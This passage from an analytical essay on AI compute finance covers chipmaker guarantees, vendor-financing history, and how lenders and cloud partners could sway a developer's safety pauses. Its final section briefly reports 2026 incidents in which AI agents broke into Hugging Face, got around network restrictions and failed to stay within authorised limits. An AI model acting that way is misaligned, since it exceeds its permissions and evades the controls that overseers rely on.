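**Owners' own capital** matters in two ways. A larger stake in the bank raises *a*, so the owner bears more of any loss. With a larger cushion of capital, shareholders, including her, absorb more losses before depositors lose anything. In the late 1920s, Chilean banks had capital equal to 20% to 30% of their assets, according to Brock, and supervisors monitored them rigorously. Only 4 of the 22 banks had to close in 1930 and 1931, although the economy shrank by 11% and then 17%. Even with this capital, the government had to intervene when the depression worsened in 1932.

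Some compute lenders may look safer than the Mexican banks on this test, but full ownership of an insurer protects policyholders only while the insurer has enough capital for its owner to bear the loss. For example, an investment firm might own all of an insurer and 30% of an AI cloud company. If the insurer has enough capital and gives the cloud company a dollar for nothing, the investment firm gains 30 cents and loses a dollar. But if the insurer has only $10 million of capital left and gives the cloud company $100 million, the investment firm gains $30 million and loses $10 million, and policyholders or a guarantee fund lose the other $90 million.

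Outside investors can stop a bad loan if they can see it and have money at stake. Colombia's banking crisis of the 1980s offers some support for this. A 1975 rule had forced foreign banks to become minority shareholders in their former subsidiaries. These former subsidiaries had fewer bad loans in the crisis than locally owned banks, and were less likely to move money out through related lending. The foreign shareholders may have monitored their local partners, but the banks may also have kept better lending habits from their years under foreign control.

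Outside shareholders are a weaker safeguard if insiders hold most of the votes, as Serfin shows. Most of the banks in the Mexican study were listed on the stock exchange, but this didn't prevent the losses.

Deposit guarantees give depositors less reason to care how the bank lends. Without a guarantee, they might withdraw their money or ask for more interest when they saw loans going to the owners. Even without guarantees, an owner can profit from looting at the other shareholders' expense as long as *b* is greater than *a*. A chipmaker that guarantees a loan has more reason than a deposit insurer to examine the borrower, because its own shareholders' money is at risk.

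**An expected rescue** can work like an unwritten guarantee. Foreign banks lent cheaply to Chilean banks because they thought the state would pay, and in 1983 it did. The effect depends on what lenders believe when they make the loan. This may be why a rescue in early Mexico was compatible with sensible lending. If bankers and their creditors hadn't counted on the rescue, it couldn't have made them careless. Lenders to AI companies might likewise take more risk if they think the government considers those companies too important to fail, even if no official has promised anything.

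The historical cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because several changed together. Mexico in the 1990s had generous deposit insurance, weak rules on insiders and poor protection for creditors all at once. Only the Mexican loan study compares related and unrelated borrowers at the same banks, and it covers a single set of conditions.

Timing is probably the most useful warning sign in this history for someone reviewing a compute loan. A related loan from a well-capitalised lender might reflect good information. An increase in such loans as the lender's capital runs down is more worrying, because its owners then have less to lose from a default. At Mexico's failing banks, most of the increase in related lending came in the last year before the owners lost control. A reviewer should compare the date of each related loan with the lender's capital on that date, and check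 who provided the capital.

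## Checking whether a deal is on market terms

An outside lender makes money on a loan only if the borrower repays it with enough interest to cover the risk. A chipmaker that lends to a customer, or guarantees the customer's debts, also earns a profit on the chips. It can therefore do well out of a loan that any outside lender would refuse. The interest rate alone won't reveal this, so a reviewer has to price each part of the deal separately:

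1. Find similar deals in which the lender has no other tie to the borrower.
2. Value any guarantee and warrants at what a stranger would charge or pay for them.
3. Add what the financier earns as a supplier.
4. Find out who would accept the deal without those extras.

### Finding a comparison

A useful comparison needs a borrower that is about as likely to pay, and a loan of similar length with similar collateral and the same repayment priority. Such matches are rare. In Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), Patrice Navarro, a partner at the law firm, warns that these contracts have no established market standard, because such deals did not exist 18 to 24 months earlier.

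In some deals, the terms of one part can be compared with those of another. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a special-purpose vehicle that is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom supports most, but not all, of the debt.

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
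| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's support, since A2 investors are also repaid first. For the deal as a whole, the support could still be worth more than that. The vehicle sold $4.5 billion of unsupported notes at 8.5%, but it might have had to offer a higher rate to borrow the entire $34.5 billion without support.

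Comparing deals is harder. At Lake Mariner, a data-centre site that will also serve Anthropic, the project companies pay 7.75% on $3.2 billion of debt even though Google backs the rent. The lenders also take the risk that the buildings will be late, and Google's support for each lease begins only when the lease does, so the rate does not show that Google's promise is worth less than Broadcom's.

### Valuing the guarantee and the warrants

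Suppose a chipmaker guarantees $1 billion of an AI cloud company's rent. A reviewer estimates that the company has a 20% chance of defaulting and that the landlord would then recover half of the money from a new tenant. On average the guarantee will cost the chipmaker $100 million. In return it receives warrants, which a standard option-pricing model values at $60 million. (The reviewer shouldn't simply compare the warrants' exercise price with today's share price, because the shares may still rise.)

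An insurer would lose $40 million on average if it offered the same guarantee for the same warrants, and it would charge extra because defaults tend to happen at the same time. So the chipmaker has undercharged by at least $40 million. But if the guarantee also lets the chipmaker sell $400 million of chips at a 75% gross margin, it earns another $300 million in gross profit.

Guarantors receive compensation in several forms. Google supported TeraWulf's development of Lake Mariner in exchange for rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The return Nvidia has disclosed for its guarantee in Ohio is exclusivity at the site.

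Markets also put a rough price on the risk that a guarantor will default, through credit default swaps, which pay out if a company defaults on its debt. According to an investment manager quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*, July's reports of an OpenAI guarantee raised the annual cost of five-year protection on Nvidia's debt from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured. Protection was still cheap at that price, so lenders had good reason to value Nvidia's promise highly.

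Nvidia's share price is a worse guide. The shares lost roughly $250 billion of value on the same reports, about the size of the guarantee under discussion. Some shareholders probably took the talks as a sign that OpenAI couldn't finance its plans alone, and so expected lower future sales for Nvidia as well. The guarantee alone would explain the whole drop only if shareholders expected Nvidia to pay every dollar and gain nothing from the deal.

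### The supplier's break-even point

The $300 million in the example is based on Nvidia's gross margin, which was 75.0% according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. At that margin, chips that sold for $100 cost Nvidia about $25 to make and deliver.

Suppose Nvidia spends $25 making chips and sells them for $100 on interest-free credit to a customer that would otherwise buy nothing. Nvidia makes $75 if the customer pays, and loses $25 if the customer defaults and Nvidia recovers nothing. It breaks even when the chance of default is 75%, because a 25% chance of receiving $100 is worth $25.

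A bank that lends the customer $100 at 10% interest gains $10 if the customer repays and loses $100 if it defaults, so the bank breaks even when the chance of default is about 9%. If the true chance is 60%, the supplier makes $15 on average and the bank loses $56. A supplier could therefore profit from a group of customers even if most of them go bankrupt.

Recovering part of the money makes an even bigger difference to the supplier. If it could always resell the returned chips for $25, it would lose nothing even on a customer certain to default, while the bank's break-even point would rise only to about 12%.

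Accounting rules provide some discipline because, under ASC 606, a company normally can't book a sale unless it will probably collect the money. But a supplier that offers a guarantee can meet this test even if the customer is risky, because an outside lender pays the supplier in cash. Suppose the lender pays Nvidia $100 for chips that cost Nvidia $25 to supply, and Nvidia guarantees $25 of their value. Even if the chips become worthless, Nvidia keeps $50. Its willingness to give such a guarantee is therefore weak evidence that the customer will succeed. A guarantee of $85 would be better evidence, since Nvidia would then lose $10 in the worst case.

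All of this assumes that Nvidia wouldn't otherwise make the sale. If another buyer would have paid $100 in cash, selling on credit costs Nvidia $100, just as lending $100 costs the bank. If Nvidia also charged 10% interest, its break-even point would be the same 9%. If another buyer is possible but not certain, the break-even point depends on how likely that buyer is.

| Chance that another buyer would have paid cash | What the supplier gives up on average | Break-even chance of default, without interest |
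|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25 | 75% |
| 50% | $62.50 | 37.5% |
| 90% | $92.50 | 7.5% |
| 100% | $100 | 0% |

In August 2026 Nvidia appeared to be near the bottom of this table. Fortune (2026) reports that Jensen Huang expected sales to grow 70% the following year, the most Nvidia's suppliers could support, and said demand was much greater. If he was right, Nvidia did not need to finance a doubtful customer to sell that year's chips.

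Several things could explain why it did so anyway. The first Ohio building isn't due until 2028, when chips may be easier to get. Nvidia's sales may also be limited by a shortage of finished buildings to put chips in, rather than a shortage of buyers. Nvidia also wants to keep a large customer from using rival chips, which matters even when it can sell everything it makes.

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers give it another reason to finance weak customers. They rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mostly because of long contracts for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If demand weakened, Nvidia would still have to pay for much of that memory. Suppose it had already committed $15 of the $25 that a chip costs and couldn't use the parts elsewhere. One more sale would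 then cost it only $10, and its break-even chance of default would rise to 90%. Nvidia would therefore be most tempted to finance weak customers in a downturn.

### Sales and shares compared

Nvidia's stake of about 3.5% in OpenAI gives it a much weaker incentive than its sales do. An extra $1 billion of chip sales earns it $750 million in gross profit. OpenAI's value would have to rise by more than $21 billion for Nvidia to gain as much through its shares.

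In total, too, Nvidia stands to gain far more from selling equipment to OpenAI than from owning its shares. Nvidia hopes to sell OpenAI roughly $600 billion of equipment by 2030, which at the same margin would yield $450 billion of gross profit. If OpenAI doubled in value, Nvidia's $30 billion stake would gain $30 billion. Nvidia would have made some of the equipment sales without financing, but even if only a tenth of them depended on its support, the profit on that tenth would exceed the gain on the shares. The shares also give Nvidia little reason not to overcharge, because it loses only 3.5 cents as a shareholder for every extra dollar OpenAI pays it.

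The Ohio guarantee looks different when Nvidia's chip sales are counted alongside its risk. Three days after the announcement, Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*, estimated from Huang's public figures that Nvidia was guaranteeing $42 billion to $85 billion, and that revenue from one generation of chips would be two to five times that amount. The guarantee's cap turned out to be $105 billion, so the $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue that Nvidia expects from each generation is only 1.4 to 1.9 times its maximum loss.

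Gross profit on one generation would be about $113 billion to $150 billion, still more than the cap. If the guarantee's expected cost were $21 billion, a fifth of the cap, it would pay for itself if at least 14% to 19% of that generation's sales depended on it. That share is small, so the guarantee could easily be a good deal for Nvidia even if no insurer would offer it.

### Who would lend without the extras

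Investors bought $4.5 billion of Anthropic's notes with no help from Broadcom, so some unconnected lenders will take the risk of a leading developer and its chips at 8.5%. The evidence for AI cloud companies is much less encouraging. *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss*, an article on the German finance site finanzen.net relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that the investment firms in Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan had not paid out any money by mid-November. As weaker borrowers showed signs of trouble, investors asked for guarantees above Nvidia's limit of 25% of a project, and they could cite Broadcom, which had covered about 85% of the Anthropic deal.

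Marc Rowan, who runs Apollo, said that many AI cloud companies would struggle to get financing without Nvidia's guarantees. He isn't neutral, because Apollo's loans are safer when Nvidia guarantees more of them, but Apollo was also one of the firms deciding whether to lend.

If nobody will lend without the guarantee, the unguaranteed loan has no market interest rate. Such a deal can still make sense for everyone involved, but Nvidia's board should approve it as a decision to spend company money on winning a sale, and other investors shouldn't take it as evidence that the customer is creditworthy.

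### Why suppliers extend credit

Economists have studied this question mostly for ordinary trade credit, such as giving a shopkeeper a month to pay for stock. Mitchell Petersen and Raghuram Rajan's *Trade Credit* (1997) found that small American firms relied more on credit from their suppliers when banks wouldn't lend to them. Petersen and Rajan argue that suppliers learn about buyers by doing business with them and can resell repossessed goods more easily than a bank could. They also describe a supplier as having an "implicit equity stake" in its customer, because it profits from future sales if the customer survives. Nvidia's implicit stake in OpenAI is worth much more than its actual shares.

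Michael Brennan, Vojislav Maksimovic and Josef Zechner showed in *Vendor Financing* (1988) that credit can serve as a hidden discount. A seller with a high margin can offer easy terms to customers who couldn't otherwise afford its goods, while still charging everyone else full price. Mike Burkart and Tore Ellingsen's *In-Kind Finance* (2004) adds that goods are harder to steal than money. A dishonest borrower can move $1 billion of cash abroad in an afternoon, but would struggle to move the chips in a data centre.

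All three papers give legitimate reasons for supplier finance, but they also imply that suppliers will have many customers that banks have turned down. Most trade credit lasts weeks or months, so a supplier soon discovers its mistakes, whereas Nvidia may not discover a mistake in Ohio for ten years.

### What happened in telecoms

Between 1998 and 2002, makers of telecoms equipment lent heavily to new network operators. According to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, Lucent, the largest North American maker, had committed $8.1 billion to its customers, about a fifth of its peak annual revenue of $37.9 billion. He puts Nortel's commitments at $3.1 billion, of which customers had drawn $1.4 billion. Figures vary with the date and with what they include. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that Lucent committed $5.7 billion in 2000 alone, and that Nortel's commitments fell from $4.1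 billion at the end of that year to $2.8 billion three months later.

When investors stopped funding the new operators, many couldn't pay their debts. Tunguz counts 47 bankruptcies among the companies that competed with the established local phone networks. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to the operator NETtel, which went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, about 14 cents per dollar of Nortel's credit. Metromedia Fiber later defaulted on an $8.1 million interest payment to Nortel, according to IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model*.

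In 2001 Lucent reported a quarterly loss of $8.8 billion and Nortel one of $19.4 billion. Most of that money wasn't lost on customer loans, though the figures often appear in warnings about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Reports $8.8-Billion Loss* attributes Lucent's loss largely to restructuring, including severance pay and write-offs of obsolete stock and equipment. Without those costs, Lucent lost $909 million. Its sales had fallen 28%, which suggests that losing customers hurt it at least as much as unpaid loans did.

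Lucent was also in a poor financial position to absorb either. Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing* describes how the company's problems in 2000 cut its share price by about 77%, and how in early 2001 it had to arrange $6.5 billion of financing for itself while analysts worried that its credit rating might fall to junk.

The closest case to a test of market terms is Winstar, a start-up that offered wireless connections to office buildings. Lucent was its main equipment supplier and a major lender. A spokesperson told Tech Monitor that Lucent gave Winstar several extensions in the days before Winstar defaulted in April 2001. Winstar's bankruptcy trustee then sued Lucent over a payment of about $188 million that Lucent had received in December 2000. A creditor can normally keep money it received more than 90 days before a bankruptcy, but for insiders the period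 is a year.

In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that Lucent had been an insider and had to return the money, although it had never formally controlled Winstar. The courts found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't yet need so that Lucent could report higher sales. They considered the companies close enough, and their dealings far enough from arm's length, to make Lucent an insider. A chipmaker that can dictate its customer's purchases runs a similar legal risk, even if its stake is well below every threshold in the accounting rules.

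Lucent's executives also had personal reasons to close doubtful sales. The SEC accused nine of them of granting or hiding side agreements and credits in at least ten transactions in fiscal 2000, in some cases to earn sales bonuses. A reviewer should ask how the people who negotiate a guarantee are paid, because a bonus based on orders rewards them years before anyone knows whether the customer will pay.

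### How chip suppliers differ from bank owners

In Mexico, loans to companies connected with a bank's owners defaulted far more often than other loans. Whether the same would happen in compute finance depends on who loses money when the borrower fails.

The steelmaker's owner in the previous section gained 60 cents from every dollar her bank lent to her company and never recovered. Nvidia cannot profit this way. If it gave OpenAI a dollar and OpenAI spent all of it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would get back 75 cents as gross profit and 3.5 cents through its shares, leaving it 21.5 cents worse off. Nvidia therefore wants its customers to have a reasonable chance of paying, but it can accept a much lower chance than a bank would.

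Nvidia doesn't take insured deposits, and it has large profits to absorb losses. In October 2026 its guarantees came to at most $118 billion, according to finanzen.net, and it had not yet paid anything under them. That maximum was less than two quarters' profit, since Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in that quarter. The guarantees were roughly a quarter of Nvidia's annual revenue, and Lucent's loan commitments were about a fifth of Lucent's, but Nvidia keeps much more of its revenue as profit.

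The kind of slump that would trigger the guarantees would also wipe out much of that profit. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens Nvidia to a central bank for these companies, but the comparison works only in good times. In a crisis, Nvidia would be losing customers and could not create money as a central bank can.

Other investors in these deals rely on borrowed money, as the Mexican banks did. The vehicle that buys Anthropic's chips borrows almost the whole purchase price. Suppose it has borrowed the full $34.5 billion, Anthropic immediately stops paying, and the chips sell for $6.9 billion less than the debt. The B investors would lose their entire $4.5 billion, and Broadcom would cover the other $2.4 billion.

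An investor in the B notes may also have borrowed. If a private fund paid for half of its B notes with a bank loan, its own investors would lose everything once the notes lost half their value. That would take a shortfall of $2.25 billion, or 6.5% of the vehicle's debt. The fund's bank would bear any further loss. This is one way banks could lose money even if Barr is right that their direct losses would be limited.

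Life insurers are closer to the Mexican case. In the US, state guarantee associations protect policyholders up to certain limits, which gives them less reason to watch how their insurer invests. The associations recover their costs from other insurers, so careful insurers help pay for the failures of careless ones.

A public rescue would shift losses even further, onto taxpayers. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could make chips cheaper to finance. She withdrew the remark within a day, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout. But the government is already involved in the Ohio campus. The Commerce Department will control its power supply, which is due to come from a $33 billion gas plant pledged by Japan, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*.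 This involvement makes it harder to believe that officials would let the project fail, even if they say beforehand that they would.

### Nvidia's defence and its critics

Nvidia points out that OpenAI will pay the lease and that another tenant could take its place. It also compares the guarantee to a long-term contract for memory, saying that both secure a scarce input for customers whose demand it can already see. Finally, it argues that AI clouds and model makers are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit histories can support. A company that multiplies its sales in a year may be a good credit risk well before it has the record bond investors want.

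In Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game*, Bryan Routledge, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says he thinks suppliers may be better investors than most because they understand the technology. He also says the deals are largely public, though the Ohio redactions weaken that point.

The best-known critic is Michael Burry, the fund manager who bet against American mortgages before 2008. He compared Nvidia's support for its customers with Enron's practices. He had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he would profit if others agreed. The comparison seems unfair to me on the main point, because Enron hid its obligations, while Nvidia has published the size of its guarantees.

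Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial bubbles, expects Nvidia to survive. But he thinks its orders could collapse if AI grows less than expected, and that creative financing would make the adjustment worse.

The dispute is about where the tenant gets its money. SB Energy's backlog of about $439 billion, presumably mostly OpenAI's rent, would average about $22 billion a year over twenty years. The chips for the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio would cost another $30 billion to $40 billion a year if OpenAI replaced them every five years. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, at over $25 billion in February 2026. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. OpenAI also has to pay for staff, electricity and other data centres, so its sales can cover all of this only if they keep growing. Most of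 the rent won't be due before 2028, so OpenAI has some time to increase them.

Revenue from real customers has grown quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in August that nearly 20 young AI companies had passed $1 billion in revenue, up from 13 in the last quarter of 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). These figures overlap. If a programmer pays a coding company $20 and it pays $15 of that to Anthropic, the two companies report a total of $35 in revenue from $20 of customer spending.

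Kress also said AI companies raised over $400 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026 and spend about 70% of it on compute. That would be about $280 billion, compared with Nvidia's $164 billion of data-centre revenue in the half-year to July. But the companies won't spend the money all at once, and much of it goes to cloud companies and other chipmakers. Venture capital also reflects what investors expect customers to pay later, and many investors also backed the telecoms start-ups.

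The best evidence in Nvidia's favour is that most of its sales don't seem to depend on its financial support. Hyperscalers, which can borrow cheaply on their own credit, bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment it sold in the quarter to October. Some of them, however, bought the chips to rent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Warning signs

None of these signs proves that a deal is bad, but each justifies a closer look at the price.

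To check whether a tenant's rent depends on new fundraising, a reviewer can compare its fixed payments for the next two years with the cash it expects from customers, minus its other costs. An investment from the chipmaker shouldn't count as customer cash. A young company may reasonably cover a gap with money it has already raised, but if it has to raise the money later, the landlord is relying on investors being willing to fund it then.

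**Repeated refinancing.** Replacing a construction loan with cheaper long-term debt when a building opens is normal. Refinancing is more worrying if the borrower keeps extending its loans and the principal never falls, or if it uses new loans to pay the interest on old ones. Lucent's extensions delayed Winstar's formal default by only a few days, but a richer supplier could delay a customer's default for years. Longer payment terms can also delay a default. Nvidia's customers took an average of 64 days to pay in October 2026, up from 45 in April, which amounts to about $24 billion of extra credit at its current sales. Nvidia attributes this partly to longer terms for customers with good credit ratings, so the increase is only weak evidence that customers are struggling to pay.

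A guarantor that charges no fee is presumably compensated in another way, such as through exclusivity or higher chip prices. The reviewer should identify and value that compensation. If the customer pays more per chip than similar buyers do, part of the price is a fee for the guarantee, and the supplier's reported sales look better than they are.

Collateral may lose its value before the loan ends. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. Nvidia disagrees, and says its software keeps improving chips customers have already installed. The length of the loan matters most if Kshirsagar is right. Suppose a company borrows $100 against chips worth $100 and repays $20 of the principal each year. If the chips lose 40% of their remaining value each year, after two years the company will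 owe $60 against chips worth $36.

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Value of the chips | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $60 | $20 |
| 2 | $60 | $36 | $24 |
| 3 | $40 | $21.60 | $18.40 |
| 4 | $20 | $12.96 | $7.04 |

The lender is most exposed at the end of the second year, so a residual value guarantee that applied only at the end of the fourth year would cover the smallest shortfall in the table but not the largest. The Ohio guarantee avoids this problem because it covers land, power and buildings, which last much longer than chips, but their value still depends on someone wanting to run a very large data centre in Pike County.

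## How financiers can affect a developer's safety decisions

A financier that would lose money from a safety delay can affect the decision without the power to overrule the developer, because its contracts can make the delay expensive for the developer.

### Routes of influence

Financiers can affect safety decisions most directly through the board. Directors approve the budget and can replace the chief executive, so a financier that elects enough of them can decide how much safety work gets done. A board observer attends meetings but can't vote. A right to be consulted, or to get advance notice of important decisions, is weaker still, but it gives the financier time to object before the developer announces them.

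A financier that receives a share of a developer's revenue gains from sales even when they are unprofitable for the developer. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If a hasty release brought OpenAI $1 billion in revenue but also led to $900 million of legal claims, Microsoft would receive $200 million and OpenAI would lose $100 million. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, so it would bear some of that loss, but much less than the $200 million it received.

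Financiers can also hold back money until the developer reaches a target. In 2025, SoftBank announced that it could cut a planned $40 billion investment in OpenAI to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. A payment that depended on launching a model by a certain date would affect safety decisions much more directly than this condition on corporate structure.

Loans usually contain covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can often demand early repayment. Suppose a covenant requires a developer to earn at least 1.5 times its interest bill each quarter, and the developer normally earns $300 million and owes $150 million in interest. If a safety pause cuts its earnings to $200 million, it earns only 1.33 times the bill and breaks the covenant, even though it can still pay the interest. The lender can then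 ask for a fee or new conditions in return for overlooking the breach.

Covenants could also protect safety. In the National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026), the law firm Goulston & Storrs suggests that lenders to AI businesses consider requiring borrowers to have reasonable AI governance, internal controls and risk policies, and to report serious model failures. The firm doesn't expect such terms to become standard soon, and its advice isn't evidence that compute loans contain them. Such terms could backfire, because a developer that would default on its loan by breaking its own safety policy has a reason to keep the policy vague.

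### What the FTC found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff described their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They anonymised or redacted much of the evidence, so readers often can't tell which partnership included a particular right.

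At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff noted that cloud companies had used these rights to varying degrees. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic.

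Some cloud companies also had rights over model releases. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively couldn't release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. The developer could still withhold the model from everyone, but it would struggle to release it cautiously in stages, for example by starting with its own service, where it can check customers' identities. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's customer verification varies by access channel, which may limit how well it can keep out malicious users.

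The cloud companies could see a lot of what their partners were doing. One viewed its partner's weekly revenue trends, and in at least one partnership the companies exchanged employees. A financier with this access might learn of a delay and its cost long before other shareholders did.

All three partnerships required the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. One cloud company thought this exposed it to little risk, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if the developer ran out of money. If a developer pauses, a cloud company in that position has less reason to press it to resume, at least while other customers want the chips.

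The FTC staff were mainly concerned with competition. They highlighted access to computing and talent, the cost of switching clouds, and the partners' access to sensitive information. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their evidence shows that cloud companies had ways to influence developers, but not that any of the companies used them to change a safety decision.

### The terms in 2026

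Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, but those products still ship first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't specify whether the licence covers a model that OpenAI has finished but decided not to release.

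OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The earlier agreement tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches people at most work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) and the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that this clause was gone. The change is probably good for safety, because the payments no longer give either company a financial reason to overstate or understate what a model can do.

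The cap also affects how much Microsoft stands to lose from a delay. If OpenAI's payments will reach the cap before 2030 anyway, a delay only postpones some of the money Microsoft receives, but otherwise Microsoft never gets that money. The companies haven't published the cap.

Anthropic's large suppliers have little formal voting power. Strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October prospectus for a planned stock-market listing. The shares generally gain votes if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. Once the listing is complete, the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

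| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested by January 2025 | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's cloud commitment by then | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
| Terms or roles in 2026 | Licence to 2032; capped revenue share to 2030 | At least $110 billion of spending by April 2036 | Shareholder, supplier and reseller |

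Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Its influence over Anthropic comes less from its shares than from being a supplier that Anthropic would find hard to replace.

### What a one-month pause costs

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, give a public price for large-scale compute. According to its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which should be in December 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month.

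Suppose Anthropic owes the $3.1 billion on take-or-pay terms and uses a quarter of the capacity to train models and the rest to serve customers. The table excludes all of Anthropic's other costs.

| One month, in billions | Normal | Training paused | Training and sales paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.65 | $5.65 | $0 |
| Fee under take-or-pay | $3.10 | $3.10 | $3.10 |
| **Left over** | **$2.55** | **$2.55** | **−$3.10** |
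| Fee if Anthropic paid only for use | $3.10 | $2.33 | $0 |
| **Left over** | **$2.55** | **$3.32** | **$0** |

Under a take-or-pay contract, Anthropic pays about $775 million for a month of training chips whether or not it uses them, so pausing training for that month leaves it with the same amount of cash as continuing. It would lose a month of research, but could offset some of that loss by using the idle chips to serve customers. If it paid only for the chips it used, pausing would save the $775 million, so take-or-pay removes one financial reward for pausing.

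Pausing sales is far more expensive. Anthropic would be $5.65 billion worse off than in a normal month, whereas it would be $2.55 billion worse off if it paid only for the compute it used. Adding the $3.1 billion fee to the $5.65 billion would count the fee twice, because Anthropic also pays it in a normal month.

A safety delay would rarely stop all sales, because customers could keep using older models. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, delaying it for a month would cost about $565 million in revenue. A long delay could cost much more. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers can also leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

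Anthropic's other compute contracts add to its fixed costs. Its commitment to Amazon averages about $917 million a month over ten years. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic has agreed since late 2025 to pay at least $417 billion regardless of business conditions. Financial Express gives a total of $895.4 billion at the end of September, which probably includes contracts that Anthropic could cancel.

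Whether these costs give financiers any leverage depends on how soon the developer needs more money. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), enough to cover the SpaceXAI fee for about 42 months. It could therefore lose a month of sales without asking anyone for money. A developer that has to refinance a loan next month would be in a much weaker position.

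An exit right can limit the cost of a long pause. The original SpaceX agreements, signed in May at $1.25 billion a month, let either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Three months' notice would have cost Anthropic about $3.8 billion. If the enlarged agreements have the same exit right, the notice period would cost about $9.3 billion. But SpaceX could also leave, and a developer that loses its chips may have to wait a long time to replace them.

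### The pauses of 2026

Both leading developers paused some of their work in 2026 despite these commitments. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

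In late September, after an agent got around network restrictions, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering the remaining training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

These decisions are good evidence that large fixed payments don't make pausing impossible, but weaker evidence that financiers had no influence. Both companies kept selling older models, so they avoided most of the cost in the last column of the table. The pauses also followed serious incidents, when carrying on could have led to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, so financiers might well have wanted a pause themselves.

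The harder test would be a model that worries the developer's safety staff but hasn't yet caused public trouble. Outsiders don't see the pauses that executives considered and rejected, and even an announced pause might have been longer without pressure from financiers. Board minutes, emails from investors, or a request to a lender to waive a covenant would be much better evidence than announced pauses.

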